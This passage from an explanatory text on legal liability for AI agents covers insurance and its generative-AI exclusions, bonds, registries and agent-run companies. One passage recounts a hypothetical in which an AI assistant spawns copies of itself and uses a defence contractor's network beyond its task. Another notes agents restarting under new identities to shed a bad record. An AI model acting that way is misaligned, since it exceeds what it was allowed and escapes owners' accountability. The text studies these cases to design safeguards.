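Even an owner who is easy to find may be unable to pay. In the earlier example, strict liability led Marta to make spot checks because she would have to pay the full £500 for a mishap. Now suppose everything she owns is worth £100. A court can still order her to pay £500, but the victim will get only £100. Lawyers call someone in this position judgment-proof.

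| Oversight | Weekly cost | Chance of a mishap | Total expected cost to Marta if she can pay £500 | Total expected cost to Marta if she has £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 10% | £50 | £10 |
| Spot checks | £15 | 4% | £35 | £19 |
| Full review | £45 | 1% | £50 | £46 |

With only £100 to lose, Marta does best by not supervising the agent at all, even though she is strictly liable. Outsiders then bear £40 of the £50 in expected weekly harm. She will also run any agent that brings in more than £10 a week, including many that do more harm than good.

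If her assets are *A* pounds, up to £500, spot checks cost her 15 + 0.04*A* and no oversight costs her 0.10*A*. The checks are cheaper once *A* is more than £250, so strict liability makes her careful only if she can pay for more than half of the mishap.

Under negligence she would owe nothing after making spot checks, so she would compare £15 with 0.10*A* and check only if she had more than £150. An owner with £200 would check her agent under negligence but not under strict liability, provided courts could always tell whether she had checked. This difference is one of the better arguments for negligence when owners are poor. Shavell analysed it in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

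The sums in the table are small, but a shop worth £100,000 whose agent could do £500,000 of damage has the same incentives as Marta. An owner can also limit their losses by putting the agent in a company with hardly any money. Even rich companies may not have enough to pay for the worst accidents. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that damages could reach hundreds of billions of dollars if an AI system controlling critical infrastructure failed.

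### Would an insurer watch the agent?

Weil and colleagues would make insurance compulsory for certain uses of AI, much as it is for driving. If we ignore the insurer's expenses, an insurer that could see how Marta supervised her agent would charge her £50 a week for no oversight, £20 for spot checks and £5 for full review. Adding the cost of the oversight would bring her totals to £50, £35 and £50, the same as for an owner who could pay the whole £500, so she would choose spot checks.

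If the insurer can't see whether Marta checks the agent, it has to charge her the same premium either way, and she saves £15 by not checking. Nobody is then watching the agent, though the victim still gets paid and Marta still has to consider whether the agent earns more than its premium.

Insurers have some reason to monitor their customers. In this example, getting Marta to check cuts the total cost by £15 a week, and she and the insurer can share that saving if monitoring her costs less than that. Weil and colleagues point out that car insurers commonly advise customers on their driving and give discounts to safe drivers. Agents should be easier to monitor than drivers because they can log everything they do. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that plans to monitor all of a company's agents, stop bad decisions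 in advance and insure the remaining risk itself. Harbor has not yet shown that this works.

An insurer also has to know which safeguards reduce risk. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally, whose new company aims to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks, and reports that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the subject, but the experiments on human approval also suggest that a safeguard may not help. If an insurer gave Marta a discount for approving every booking, she might just click "approve" without checking.

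Many agents may also fail at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which can pass a whole run of defective goods and cause thousands of identical claims. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 4% chance of a £500 mishap in a given week. If the mishaps are independent, the insurer will pay about £200,000 a week, and rarely more than £20,000 above or below that. If every shop uses the same model and they all fail together, it will on average pay nothing in 24 weeks out of 25 and £5 million in the other. The long-run average is the same, but an insurer with £250,000 in reserve could not pay the £5 million.

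For catastrophes too large to insure, Weil and colleagues propose wider use of punitive damages. A company whose near miss revealed a risk of disaster could then owe far more than the harm it caused, while it could still pay. That might influence a large developer, but not an owner who can't afford ordinary damages.

### What insurers covered in 2026

Until recently, many insurers covered AI accidents without having planned to, because ordinary liability policies didn't mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI". According to Lyons, this began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Most American general liability insurers base their policies on the office's standard forms. Marta's agent would meet the broadest exclusion's definition of generative AI, which is a system trained on data that can create content or responses,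 including text and code.

Insurance Journal (2026) describes three versions of the exclusion. If Marta's shop were in the United States, her cover would depend on which version her insurer used.

| Form | What it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI | What Marta might have to pay for herself |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | The cyclist's wrist, as well as the claims in the next row |
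| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | A falsehood about a rival shop, or a photograph copied into a listing |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work | Burns from a lamp with a bracket that the agent designed |

The meaning of "arising out of" is open to dispute. Marta could say that the cyclist's injury arose out of a badly placed pallet, and the insurer could reply that an AI system chose the place. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that there was not yet a leading case on how courts would interpret such exclusions. The insurer Berkley has an even broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and the liability of company directors. It includes a customer's failure to notice that somebody else's content came from AI.

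It is unclear how many insurers use these exclusions. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the three standard forms, did not know how many were adopting them. McMullin expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI risks instead. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that the market was split, with no clear standard. Two months later, Lucas (2026) described in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* how exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies while most policyholders had not checked theirs. Kenneally told Hinton that most companies have not bought policies specifically for AI. An owner can therefore pay her premiums every year and still be unable to pay a court judgment when her agent hurts somebody.

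If a legislature required insurance that few insurers sold, it would in effect ban agents for anyone who couldn't cover the losses alone. Amazon could cover them, but Marta would have to give up her agent. Lam defends the exclusions by arguing that without them, insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all.

### Deposits in advance

A bond would require Marta to deposit £500 with a public agency before starting the agent. She would lose the money if there was a mishap, and otherwise get it back when she retired the agent. Nobody would need to watch how she supervised the agent, because her own money would be at stake. A deposit of just over £250 would be enough to make her check, but it would pay for only about half of the damage.

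But someone with £100 can't deposit £500. For larger risks, the cost of borrowing could also stop people from running safe agents. A £500,000 bond financed at 8% would cost £40,000 a year even if the agent never hurt anyone. If a bank posted the bond for Marta, it would have to worry about how well she supervised the agent, just as an insurer would. The deposit would also have to grow with the number of agents, since she could start ten copies in an afternoon.

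Xu suggests that agents without assets stake their reputation instead of money. An agent that defaulted on a loan would damage its record and find it harder to get work. That might reassure a lender, but it wouldn't help the cyclist pay a doctor. In Xu's design, an agent can also issue itself an identity whenever it starts up, so one with a damaged record might restart under a new identity.

### Putting a name on the agent

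Arbel and colleagues imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's system and sends out small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one named in the records.

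To prevent this, they propose a public registry. An agent would have to present a digital credential before making a purchase or taking any other significant action in public. The other party would check it in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. The credential would lead to a registered company with an identifiable human owner. The courier wouldn't necessarily learn Marta's name, but the cyclist's lawyer could trace the pallet to the courier, the courier's booking to the company, and the company to Marta.

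Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because a pedestrian doesn't choose which agent's vehicle hits her, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They would require agents to identify themselves and businesses to check, possibly by making businesses that don't check jointly liable. A courier that accepted an anonymous booking might then have to pay for the cyclist's wrist injury, so she could be compensated even if the agent's owner had no money. The checks would burden small firms. Criminals running open-source models on their own computers would not register, but they would find it harder to buy things.

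### A company run by agents

The registered company in this proposal is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It can hold money, make contracts and be sued. The agent in charge has a digital key and can give other agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. Anything an agent does with a valid credential counts as the company's own act, so it can't escape liability by arguing that an agent exceeded its instructions. Arbel and colleagues consider this a modest step beyond the laws of Wyoming and Tennessee, which already recognise some organisations that govern themselves through software.

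By default, the owners would risk only what they had put into the company. Arbel and colleagues argue that this would encourage people to register. Courts could still take an owner's personal assets if the company had too little capital, if she had mixed its money with her own, or if she had used it to commit fraud. She would also remain liable for her own negligence.

An A-corp would give the cyclist a defendant, but if it held only £100, it would have the incentives shown in the table. For an AI manager trying to preserve the company's money, no oversight would cost £10 a week and spot checks would cost £19. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to eliminate badly run A-corps, but here the careless company is cheaper to run than the careful one. The owner could keep it cheaper by withdrawing the profits every week.

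A company with good prospects has more to lose. If it has £100 in the bank and future business worth another £200, bankruptcy would cost it £300, which is enough to make spot checks worthwhile. This works only if the owner can't quickly move the agent and its customers to a new company. Taking the owner's personal assets would require a lawsuit after somebody had been hurt, so it would be better to require enough capital or insurance before the company started trading. Arbel and colleagues are open to increasing owners' liability, even to unlimited liability, if experience shows that this is necessary.

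Even if owners are liable, some victims will go unpaid because the owner can't be found or can't pay. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. It is funded by a levy on motor insurers, which careful drivers help pay through their premiums. A similar fund for agents could compensate those victims, but it would give no owner a reason to supervise an agent more closely, and it would need enough insured owners to cover the harm caused by the rest.
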